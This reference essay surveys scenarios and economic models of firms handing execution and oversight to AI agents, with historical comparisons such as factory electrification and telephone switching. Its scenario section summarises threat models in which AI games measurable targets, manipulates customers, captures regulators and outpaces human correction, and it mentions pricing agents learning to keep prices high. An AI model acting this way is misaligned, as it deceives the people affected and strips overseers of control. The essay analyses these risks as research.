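Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an early version in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI gets better at whatever people can measure, which is only a stand-in for what they want. An insurer that scored its AI agents on complaints per thousand claims, for example, might find them discouraging customers from complaining. Corporations that use AI to increase measured profit eventually do so by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors still own the shares, but they rely on advisers who mislead them. For a while people notice such problems and correct the measures, but eventually they can't follow the AI's reasoning well enough to do so. Christiano gives no dates and expects a slow decline rather than a sudden collapse.

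Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) is more directly about firms. Software companies sell "management assistant" tools that recommend more profitable decisions, and managers soon find that the tools can run their teams directly. Companies that leave decisions to people begin to fall behind, so automation spreads upward and sometimes reaches the chief executive. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until this "production web" can run without the rest of the economy. Critch mainly argues that no particular company drives the result. If one refuses to automate, another takes its place, so a remedy would have to bind all of them. Critch gives no timetable for this version. Kulveit and colleagues draw on both Christiano and Critch, so the agreement among these accounts is weaker evidence than it looks.

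Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect automation to start with a firm's junior employees and move up. In their example, set in 2030, an AI system works 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee for $10,000 a year. Most firms respond by hiring fewer beginners rather than by dismissing staff. Better systems then end junior hiring altogether, and a recession or a bad quarter gives companies an excuse for layoffs. Managers go next. Top executives go last because, Drago and Laine observe, they make these decisions, though in a few firms the board replaces them too. Each step depends on the release of better AI, and Drago and Laine give no dates for the steps, though they insist that the problem is not one for 2050. They accept that unions, regulation, skeptical leaders or weak competition could slow the process.

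In Drago and Laine's scenario, a firm loses its beginners first, while in Cotton-Barratt's it loses its managers and keeps human employees for tasks that suit people. If Drago and Laine are right, the earliest sign at an insurer would be a drop in hiring of trainee claims handlers, which could be mistaken for an ordinary hiring freeze. Anticipatory disinvestment would cause the same drop before AI agents could do the trainees' work.

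Jerry Davis, writing for the business school IMD in March 2026, also thinks that companies with no people could appear soon. He calls them algorithmic corporations and argues that governments already have the tools to prevent them, if they choose to. In his view, the outcome depends on lawmakers, whereas Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues, expect competition to wear down any restraint.

### Why it might take decades

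Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect firms to change at the same pace as they did with earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they accept that AI may become as important as electricity but expect its economic effects to take decades. They distinguish four processes, each with its own limit on how fast it can go.

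Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. The cost of computing slows it, and so does researchers' tendency to concentrate on popular ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis of more than a billion citations that found new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields with more papers. They give these limits little weight because they think their conclusion holds even if AI speeds up invention without bound.

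Innovation, the step that turns methods into products, is limited by the need for practice in the real world. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and refining the system, but took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Much of what a company knows is also unwritten, so an insurer's AI agents might have to learn from its own claims handlers how it treats a loyal customer with a weak claim. Lessons from another insurer would help only in part.

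Adoption, the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product, takes time because people must change their habits and learn what can go wrong. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours and raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply a gain of about a quarter during the hours of use, so the total gain was small mainly because the hours were few. These figures are now two years old and come from before agents could do much.

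Adoption is slower still for high-stakes decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, including insurance risk prediction, and found that most rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. They give safety as a major reason. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition.

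In these scenarios, AI spreads slowly through firms because organizations, norms and laws have to change first. Factories, for example, gained little from electric power until their owners redesigned them around it, which took decades.

Amdahl's law, which Pistillo and colleagues used to argue that partial handovers create pressure for complete ones, also helps explain this view. If inventing better AI takes two years of a twenty-year process, making that step instantaneous still leaves eighteen years. The handover gets much faster only if AI also shortens the time an insurer needs to test products, retrain staff and satisfy its regulator.

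### Who keeps control in the slow scenario

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the handover would ever be complete. They expect that as automated work becomes cheap, people will move to work that is still scarce, and more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They concede that having a person approve every AI action usually fails, because the approver stops checking carefully or the firm loses to a less safe competitor. They expect firms to use other controls instead. People at an insurer could control the system without reading every file by auditing a sample of claims each week, stopping automatic payments when refusals jump above a set level, and giving each agent access only to the files it needs.

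"AI as Normal Technology" expects market forces to be the main thing keeping people in control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to make business sense. Its main example is driverless cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, led its competitors on safety, while Uber had to sell its driverless unit and Cruise, which lost its license, was due to shut down in 2025. But a few companies are a small sample, and a crash is easy to see. A customer whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim may never learn that the refusal was wrong, and other customers almost certainly won't.

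Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this problem. They list industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, in which companies cut corners on safety because someone else bore the cost, and they say these races ended once regulation made the companies pay. The effect of competition on insurers therefore depends on who pays for an agent's mistakes. If customers do, competition will favor insurers that remove their checkers, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, but if the insurer pays through fines, lawsuits or lost business, competition may favor those that keep them.

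### The reply from the AI 2027 side

In mid-2025 the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper first objects that the slow view rests on cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts, whereas the most aggressive adopters will set the speed. It adds that employees bring in AI without waiting for their employers, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also argues that AI is nearly trivial to fit into existing work because it is general and in some ways resembles a person, so a lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal.

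These figures show that AI advice spreads quickly, but a doctor who asks AI for warnings about a treatment plan still decides on the treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the 40% figure counts people who have used AI without measuring how often they use it. The figures are weaker evidence of how quickly an insurer could move from advice to agents that settle claims. Unlike an employee's private use of a chatbot, that move requires new systems, new permissions and a decision about who is responsible for errors.

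The aggressive-adopter argument is stronger where firms can enter a market freely. An insurance startup that let agents settle every claim could set the pace for the industry if it offered lower prices and stayed in business. But it would need a license, as Cruise did, and a regulator could revoke it.

The AI Futures Project also disputes the limit on learning from experience. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so two decades of driverless-car development may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data rather than a fixed limit. If AI learns more from fewer examples, an insurer's agents might pick up its unwritten rules from a few hundred files. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning about roads, objects and other people. Still, the two decades show how slowly past systems learned, and Narayanan and Kapoor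 need a further reason to expect the same from future ones.

The AI Futures Project says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is over self-improvement. It expects AI to enter a loop of improving itself between 2027 and 2035, and to become capable enough to overturn their estimates of what AI can't do. The loop would run inside AI companies, which the group considers the most important adopters, along with the government and the military. Few regulations slow AI companies, and they could use the resulting AI to overcome other obstacles, for example to help cut red tape. The group concedes that factories will face more barriers because they need robots and refitting, and that some organizations will resist for as long as they can.

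Narayanan and Kapoor accept that self-improvement might speed up the invention of methods, but they expect AI research to be automated gradually rather than in one sudden jump. The reply is that steep growth can also be gradual. The insurer's timetable depends on what happens after self-improvement begins. Superintelligent AI that can redesign a claims department and persuade a regulator would remove many of the limits on innovation and diffusion, while AI that only writes better software would leave most of them in place.

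### The scenarios side by side

The durations in this table start from different events, and several cover different things, so a shorter one doesn't always mean a faster change inside one firm.

| Scenario | What hands execution to AI | What hands over review and decisions | Duration | What could slow or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Agents that code and do research better than staff | A race with rival companies, then growing trust in the AI's advice | About two and a half years at the leading AI company, from close supervision to nominal human roles | A vote to slow down, backed by state action against rivals; in the story this delays superintelligence by about four months |
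| *What fully automated firms will look like* | AI that can do nearly any job, which Patel assumes | The advantages of copying and merging AI workers and managers, then competition | None given | Rivals' private data and industry knowledge |
| Cotton-Barratt | Reliable AI tools and workflows that managers rebuild around them | Savings from automating management; price competition closes slow firms | About fifteen years, and still incomplete in 2041 | Laws that require human officers and directors, though these posts become nominal |
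| Kulveit and colleagues | Competition, easy copying, lighter rules for AI than for staff, and less investment in human skills | The same pressures, which penalize firms that insist on oversight | None given; sympathetic readers suggest ten years or less | Oversight rules, taxes on AI revenue and social norms, none of which the authors consider an adequate plan |
| Christiano | AI's skill at reaching measurable targets | Reasoning that people can no longer match or follow | None given; a slow decline | People correcting the targets, while they still can |
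| Critch | Management software that raises profits | Firms with human decision-makers fall behind | None given in 2021; a later piece gives dates of 2030 to 2040 | Rules that bind all firms, since another firm replaces any that refuses |
| Drago and Laine | AI that costs less than junior staff, and rivals that use it | Better AI, recessions and shareholder pressure; at the top, a choice by the board | None given, but well before 2050 | Regulation, unions, skeptical leaders or weak competition |
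| Narayanan and Kapoor | Tested products, after firms reorganize | People keep control through audits, monitoring and limits on access | Decades, and perhaps never complete | Costly errors, safety regulation and the time organizations need to change |

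## Economic models of when firms remove the human

Most of the scenarios assume that human checking eventually costs a firm more than it is worth, but few give a way to tell when that has happened. Simple economic models can help by comparing the time and money a human step takes with the errors it prevents. They show why one insurer might drop its claims reviewers within a year while another keeps them for decades.

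### How much a human step slows the work

Amdahl's law, on which Pistillo and colleagues base their case that firms lose by holding back, also limits what faster agents can do for a process that still includes people. If people take up a share *h* of the elapsed time, waiting included, and AI makes everything else *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor *S*:

*S* = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

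If people account for a fifth of the time an insurer takes to settle a claim, *h* is 0.2. Agents that do the rest ten times faster make the whole process about 3.6 times faster, and agents that do it 100 times faster make it about 4.8 times faster. The speed-up cannot exceed 5 unless people also take less time. The insurer would gain more by keeping the slower agents and halving the time people take, which would make the process about 5.6 times faster.

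*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff, estimates that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the figure as 80% of session delays, which would leave open how much of a session is delay. The sentence Pistillo and colleagues quote from the study is about the sessions themselves, so the idle-time reading has better support.

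With *h* at 0.8, a version of Claude that worked ten times faster would make a session only about 1.2 times faster. Removing the waiting would make the session five times faster, but the company as a whole would not run five times faster.

One reason is that sessions overlap. By August 2026, interactive agent hours at Anthropic outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Someone with five sessions open, each active a fifth of the time, has on average one agent working at any moment. If the sessions never had to wait, all five agents would work at once and produce five times as much to read. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents write. Reading twice as much would fill the whole week, so with five times as much, staff would have to leave most of it unread.

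While an agent waits, a person is sometimes deciding what to do. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* lists instructions, decisions, feedback and approvals among the things agents wait for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. An employee who takes an hour to reply may have spent it working out what to build. Cutting that hour means letting Claude choose, which can waste more time than it saves if Claude chooses poorly.

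Much of a company's work happens outside these sessions. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, code commits (saved changes to software) per engineer rose 5.1-fold between the end of 2025 and mid-2026. Contracts per legal worker rose 3.1-fold and deals per salesperson 1.7-fold. Anthropic expects people to keep making sales calls, and deals also have to wait for customers. Growing demand for Claude may explain part of the rise in deals, so AI's contribution could be even smaller. Employees' time in meetings rose by a median of 20%.

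The software engineer Lorin Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs an insurer almost nothing. A customer waiting for payment costs it more, but much of that wait may be for a builder's estimate. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) also recalls a central idea of cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science, that automation changes people's work rather than reducing it. Anthropic's staff now spend time setting up, directing and monitoring agents. Business Today reports that this work made up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. The human share of time may therefore fall more slowly than the human share of tasks.

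### When to drop the reviewer

A reviewer costs time but also catches mistakes. The following rule is this reference's own illustration of the trade-off. Drop the reviewer when:

*w* + *d* > *e* × *L*

A firm saves money by removing a human reviewer when *w* + *d* > *eL*, where *w* is the reviewer's wage cost per case, *d* is the cost of the delay per case, *e* is the number of errors the reviewer prevents per case, and *L* is the firm's loss from each error. The break-even loss per error is therefore (*w* + *d*)/*e*. Suppose reviewing a claim costs an insurer $4 in wages and $2 in delay, and the reviewer prevents one error in every 100 claims. The break-even loss is $6 divided by 0.01, or $600. If an error typically costs the insurer less than that, it saves money by dropping the reviewer. The insurer might drop reviewers for spoiled-food claims but keep them for house-fire claims.

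Suppose an error on one type of claim costs the insurer $1,000. The insurer keeps its reviewer at first, but a change in any one of the four terms can reverse that decision.

| What happens | Term that changes | Break-even loss | Loss per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | $600 | $1,000 |
| Competition: rivals pay sooner and customers leave | Delay cost rises from $2 to $8 | $1,200 | $1,000 |
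| Capability: agents make fewer errors | Errors prevented fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| Liability: the law leaves part of the loss with customers | Loss per error falls from $1,000 to $400 | $600 | $400 |
| Choice: the board wants an AI-run insurer and values removal at $5 a claim | Effective wage cost rises from $4 to $9 | $1,100 | $1,000 |

Capability has the largest effect here because the number of errors prevented is a divisor. To have the same effect as the tenfold improvement in the table, competition would have to raise the cost of delay from $2 to $56 a claim. That is hard to imagine for a claim over a spoiled freezer, but an AI developer racing its rivals could lose far more than $56 when an approval holds up a training run.

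A board might also choose to keep people reviewing claims because the work trains the senior adjusters it will need later. If it counts $3 of the $4 wage as the price of that training, the break-even loss falls to $300. A government can require a human signature regardless of the break-even loss.

The reviewer's own errors lower *e*, which counts the errors a reviewer corrects minus those the reviewer introduces. Suppose agents get 2% of claims wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong claims and mistakenly changes 0.2% of the right ones prevents a net of about one error per 100 claims. Once agents get fewer than about 1 claim in 300 wrong, a reviewer with the same rates introduces more errors than they correct. The firm would then benefit from removing the reviewer even if the reviewer worked for free.

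These two rates also determine who should act last. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economist Zhong that gives each person or agent in a chain a score, the chance of correcting an error divided by the chance of introducing one. The highest scorer should go last. The reviewer above scores 300. An auditing agent that corrects 90% of errors but introduces errors into 1% of correct files scores 90, so the person should follow the agent. If the agent's next version introduces errors into only 0.1% of correct files, it scores 900 and should follow the person. An insurer that still had the person act last would make 1.2 more errors per 1,000 claims than if the agent went last.

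Zhong's result applies to yes-or-no decisions in which the right action is known and only the execution can go wrong. Checking whether a policy was in force on a given date comes close to meeting these conditions, but deciding whether to fight a storm claim in court does not. Hadfield and Koh expect people to act last for now, though they don't think this is inevitable. They also cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which AI alone did better than people and AI together, so on some tasks a human reviewer may already make the result worse.

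A firm's risk depends on whether errors happen together, as well as on the average loss. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI errors may be more correlated than human ones because firms copy the same agent. Suppose agents settle 10,000 insurance claims a day, each with a 1% chance of a $600 error. If the errors are independent, the insurer loses about $60,000 every day. If all the copies fail together, it loses nothing on 99 days out of 100 and $6 million on the other. The average loss is the same, but the second pattern could bankrupt a small insurer. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would almost certainly notice such a failure after reading ten files. An insurer could stop reviewing every claim and pay someone to read a small sample before the day's payments go out.

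The liability term depends on how much of the loss the firm bears. Hadfield and Koh explain that few legal systems hold people liable for harm they could not foresee or prevent, and an agent with very general instructions may do things nobody foresaw. Lawmakers could make firms register each agent to a person or company that answers for everything it does, which would put the whole loss into *L* and lead insurers to keep reviewers longer. Alternatively, the law could treat the agent as a legal person with assets that a court can seize. If an insurer could lose only the $10,000 it had placed in the agent's name, it would have little reason to pay a reviewer to prevent larger losses. In practice, court awards and insurance terms will determine the size of the loss.

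### Why the last step may be sudden

The removal rule treats each reviewer separately, but a claim passes through several steps, and a failure at one can spoil the rest. Economists describe such work with weak-link models, in which the worst-performed task limits the whole, as the slowest station limits an assembly line. Amdahl's law applies the same idea to time, since the steps that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole process can become.

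The O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer introduced in 1993, applies a similar idea to quality. Its name comes from the rubber seal whose failure led to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. If a job has *n* steps, the value of the result is:

*V* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

*V* is the value of a perfect result and each *q* is the quality of one step, such as the chance of getting it right. Because the terms multiply, a weak step lowers the total value more when the other steps are good. Suppose a correctly settled claim is worth $1,000 to an insurer and takes five steps, one of which an agent would get right 90% of the time, compared with 99% for staff. If the other four steps are each 99% reliable, using the agent costs the insurer about $86 a claim on average. If they are each 80% reliable, it costs about $37. An agent that saved $50 a claim in wages would therefore be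 worth using only at the less reliable insurer. The best-run firms could be among the later ones to hand over work, although they would also gain the most once agents surpassed their staff.

On the time side, the gains come mostly at the end, as they did for the insurer that cut a claim from 72 hours to 3. Suppose agents are 100 times faster than people:

| Share of the original time handed to agents | Speed-up of the whole process |
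|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 |
| 95% | 17 |
| 100% | 100 |

Handing over the last 5% to AI makes the process about six times faster again. The jump can be larger when people work office hours. Suppose a claim arrives at six on a Friday evening and needs two human checks of ten minutes each. It waits 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. Automating one check saves only ten minutes, because the claim still has to wait for a person to do the other. Automating both also removes the wait. An insurer might see so little benefit in automating one check that it automates neither for years, then both at once.

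A slow climb followed by a sudden last step requires several conditions. Every step must be necessary, and the human step must delay the others. Agents must be much faster than people at the steps they have taken over. If they were only twice as fast, handing over the last 5% would raise the speed-up from 1.9 to 2, too small a gain to notice. The firm must also benefit from the extra speed, and an agent must eventually be good enough at the last task. If no agent is, or if the law reserves the task for a person, the climb ends in a plateau.

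A firm can also avoid the jump by having people review decisions after they take effect. An insurer can pay small claims immediately and have staff audit them the following week, so customers don't wait. This works where the firm can correct a mistake afterwards, for instance by recovering an overpayment from the next premium, but it would not work for a decision to demolish a damaged house.

Human members may also slow a team in ways unrelated to their own tasks. Hadfield and Koh ask whether agents might work better with other agents, partly because they can monitor one another at speeds and levels of complexity that people cannot follow. They have no measurements. If so, a firm would gain more than twice as much from replacing a team's last two people as from replacing only one of them, which gives it another reason to wait and then replace both together.

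### How large firms grow and what they delegate

If agents remove the limits that people place on a firm, the firm may grow as well as speed up. Economists have long cited the cost of coordinating people to explain why one big company doesn't make everything. Hadfield and Koh note that people can pass on only part of what they know, and that employers pay to monitor them because most dislike work. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers might be able to train them not to shirk.

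Hadfield and Koh describe two ways this could enlarge firms. An insurer's agents would produce training data as they settled claims, and the insurer could copy each improvement to all of them, so costs would keep falling at the firm with the most claims. Agents that learned one business might also transfer their skills to another, which would let the insurer expand into, say, home repair or lending. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, as it becomes cheaper to keep different skills in one firm, the economy eventually shifts abruptly from many specialized companies to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

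That would affect how the handover spreads. A regional insurer might never automate its claims department, because a much larger company took its customers first. Dwarkesh Patel expects similar growth in his essay on fully automated firms. Hadfield and Koh are more cautious about the consequences. They note that a large firm doesn't necessarily have market power, and that market power doesn't necessarily harm consumers. They also stress that developers cannot be sure what goals their agents pursue, and compare this to a contract that cannot cover every situation. Monitoring costs could return as companies pay to watch agents instead of staff.

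Large firms still have to decide what to delegate. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) explains that owners give managers discretion so that they can respond to things nobody predicted. A manager ordered to buy raw materials at a fixed price would miss the savings if the market price fell, and one ordered to buy at the lowest price might end up with an unreliable supplier. Where someone can calculate the best decision in advance, discretion is worth less, and the owners can give the job to a machine.

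Fagan expects companies to spin off such routines into separate entities that run on detailed instructions in a charter or contract. His example is a newsletter that gathers articles, sends them to subscribers and collects payment without a manager. An insurer could do the same with a storm policy that pays a fixed sum whenever the wind at a named weather station passes a set speed. A dispute over whether wind or neglect brought down a roof would be harder to handle this way. Fagan writes that no corporation today eliminates managerial discretion, because circumstances change in unforeseen ways.

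This boundary was clearer when automation meant fixed rules. An agent that can read about a supplier's labor disputes and adjust its order exercises some discretion. Fagan's argument is therefore a more reliable guide to which decisions firms will hand over first than to which they will never hand over.

### Whether competition removes slow firms

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to penalize firms that insist on human oversight. How quickly this forces firms to change depends on how long they can survive without changing. The insurer's automated rival charges 12% less. If the insurer has a 5% margin and matches that price without cutting costs, it loses 7% of its premiums each year, and spare capital worth 15% of premiums would last about two years. With a 20% margin, it would still earn 8% after matching the price, and competition might never force it to change.

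The insurer could also keep its price and accept losing customers. If 10% leave each year, it has 59% of them after five years. If most people compare prices at every renewal, it may have only a year or two before most of them are gone. Its rivals also need time to grow. A new insurer that starts with 1% of the market and doubles every year takes almost six years to reach half of it. Regulators also generally require insurers to hold more capital as they write more policies, which can slow their growth.

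Competition should therefore remove slow firms quickly where margins are thin, customers switch easily and rivals can enter and expand. The economist Chad Syverson's 2004 study of American ready-mixed concrete plants supports the point about switching. Concrete is expensive to transport, so plants compete mainly with their neighbors. Where plants stood close together, the least productive were missing and the survivors had more similar productivity. Where buyers had fewer plants to choose from, inefficient ones stayed in business. Similarly, Fagan describes a tax-filing service with no traceable owner that undercuts its rivals because nobody can tax it. He expects the rivals to decline, particularly if customers don't care which service they use.

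AI could change how strong this selection is. Hadfield and Koh expect AI shopping agents to search more easily than people and have more information about what is on offer, which can intensify competition. A customer whose agent checked every insurer at each renewal would no longer stay out of habit, so the slow insurer's five years might shrink to one.

Agents that set prices could have the opposite effect. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017. If AI-run insurers did the same, they would keep much of what they saved on staff as profit instead of cutting premiums by 12%. Slow insurers could then keep their reviewers and survive for years, and the pressure to remove the reviewers would come from shareholders who had seen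 the rivals' profits.

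## How long firms took to reorganize around earlier technologies

Firms need time to remove people even where doing so would clearly be profitable, and economic historians have measured how long firms took to reorganize around earlier technologies. Their best-known case is the electric motor. Customers could buy electric power from 1882, but American factories gained little from it until the 1920s. Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their forecast that the transition to AI will take decades on that delay.

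### Factory electrification

In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts ran from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how this constrained the work. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

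Owners of early electric factories replaced the steam engine with a large motor but kept the shafts, belts and layout. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. From the 1890s, some owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. This system, called group drive, let one department shut down or work late by itself. Unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts, became the usual method only after the First World War.

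Devine's figures for American manufacturing let one compare the spread of motors with the results:

| Year | Electric motors' share of machine-driving capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 electric motors drove more than half of factory machinery, yet output per hour had grown only 28% in twenty years. It grew 72% in the next ten. A survey would count an insurer as an AI adopter if it gave every claims handler an agent, even if each file still passed the same desks in the same order. Like a mill that ran 1,200 looms from one motor, that insurer would have adopted the technology without reorganizing its work.

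The gains came from the new layout. Power usually made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so even large savings on power mattered little. With unit drive, owners could place machines in the order of the work and run overhead cranes through the space the shafts had filled. A breakdown stopped only one machine. In 1901 an engineering professor summarized reports of 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineers' meetings, but national figures for the 1920s also suggest such gains.

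Engineers understood this by 1901, but factories waited another twenty years. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) compared this delay with the delay in productivity gains from computers, which puzzled many economists at the time. His main explanation was that owners lost money by replacing plants that still worked, even if those plants suited water or steam. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes a further reason, that architects and engineers had to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places before enough of them knew how to build the new kind.

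Factory owners also depended on their suppliers. According to Devine, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products to unit drive by 1904. Cheap power came late too. In 1909 factories still generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity on site, but by 1919 they bought the power for most of it. Some owners never rebuilt, and one shoe factory in Maine used a motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

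Electric motors don't explain the whole productivity surge of the 1920s. An unsigned web summary of David's 1990 paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, attributes about half of the acceleration in productivity growth to them. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, point out that industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, because war and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe. Expensive labor gave owners a reason to reorganize just as they were building new plants. The forty-year delay therefore partly reflects when labor became expensive, which might happen after a shorter or longer time with another technology.

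### Organizational complementarities and the J-curve

Two changes are complementary when each is worth more if the firm also makes the other. Suppose adding agents to the insurer's present workflow saves $1 a claim, and putting every file into a new standard format costs $2 a claim. Making both changes saves $8 a claim, because agents can settle standardized files without help. A manager who tests each change alone sees a small gain from the first and a loss from the second, and so has little reason to try both. The firm has to pay for both before it knows whether the combination works.

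In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain how such spending distorts productivity statistics. Retraining, new procedures and reorganized data are investments, but national accounts mostly omit them because there is nothing physical to count. Suppose 100 staff each settle 1,000 claims a year. The insurer assigns ten of them to clean up old records, and output falls to 900 claims per employee. Two years later, 60 staff and their agents settle 120,000 claims, or 2,000 per employee. The 900 figure understates productivity because it leaves out the value of the ten employees' work on the records. The 2,000 figure overstates it because the cleaned records contribute to output but aren't counted as capital. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

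After adjusting for spending of this kind on computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson put American productivity at the end of 2017 at 15.9% above the official level. In their 2018 working paper the gap was 11.3% at the end of 2004, so it was still widening decades after firms began buying computers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a small but growing effect for AI, which then meant mostly prediction software. Kristina McElheran and colleagues studied American manufacturers with Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021, which are more recent but also predate AI agents. Plants that adopted AI lost productivity at first, and the losses were greater at older firms.

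Disappointing early results are weak evidence of whether AI will succeed or fail, because a useful technology can go through the early dip of the J-curve and a useless one would also produce a dip. An insurer's board can tell which it has only by checking whether the cleaned records and new procedures have made any single type of claim cheaper to settle.

### Telephone switching

The American telephone company AT&T automated the work of operators who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, a job that looked much simpler than running a factory. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, and AT&T installed its first dial service in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service reached 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Its last manual exchange closed in 1978.

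Cost and labor drove the change. A network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. Large cities so needed more operators per call as they grew, and AT&T feared it would run out of suitable young women to hire. Its engineers expected machines to cut the number of operators needed by 70% to 80%.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace AT&T's early delay to the work operators did besides connecting calls. Operators looked up numbers, timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers in emergencies. Before AT&T could remove them, it needed other ways to do this work, as well as new telephones, new directories and customers willing to dial for themselves. Callers were used to asking for an exchange by name, which they couldn't dial until AT&T began printing letters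 beside the digits. Regulators also had to approve changes to prices.

An insurer's claims reviewer could be in a similar position. She catches errors, but she may also train new staff, notice that one roofer's invoices keep recurring, and calm customers whose claims the company has refused. If the insurer replaced her with an auditing agent that only catches errors, it would discover later that this other work was no longer being done.

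The later delay had a different cause. Machines saved the most where the network was most complex, so small rural exchanges had little to gain until equipment improved or towns grew. AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, so no rival could take its customers by automating sooner. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation still gave it a reason to automate, because it could use capital spending to justify higher rates. But the case provides little evidence about how long a firm facing competition would wait.

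The slow change to dial did not protect existing operators. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that a decade after a city changed to dial, its existing operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work. They also found that later cohorts of young women got other jobs, mostly in offices and services.

### Driverless cars

Safety has determined how quickly driverless cars have come into use. In 2004 the American defense research agency DARPA held a desert race for them, and the best entry covered about seven miles of a roughly 140-mile course. Five vehicles finished the following year's race. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In 2026 Waymo carries paying passengers in several American cities, and remote staff advise its cars in situations the software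 can't confidently handle. People still drive almost all other vehicles.

Much of the wait comes from the number of trials needed to show that a system is reliable. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, so it takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*. American roads have about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles driven, so a company would need some 250 million miles without a death to show, on deaths alone, that its cars were safer. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025, sixteen years after it started. Minor crashes are more frequent and give earlier evidence, but they are an imperfect guide to fatal ones.

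The same formula helps explain why some insurance work could pass to AI quickly. To show that an agent gets fewer than 1 in 100 pet claims wrong, the insurer needs about 300 consecutive correct ones, which a large department could check in a day. To show that an agent makes a bankrupting error less than once in 10,000 days, the insurer would need about 30,000 days without one, or 82 years.

### From trading floors to algorithms

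In stock trading, the time people took to respond became a reason to trade elsewhere. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) began to route small orders electronically in 1976, but for thirty years its specialists, the traders who managed the market in each stock, continued to handle trades on the floor. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, adopted rules that protected a displayed price from being bypassed only if it was available automatically, so traders could ignore a price that depended on a person's reply.

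The NYSE extended automatic trading across its floor in 2006 and 2007. According to the SEC, the average time to execute a small order there fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over the same period, the exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79% to 25% as newer electronic markets took the business. The SEC wrote in 2010 that estimates typically attributed half or more of American share volume to high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second.

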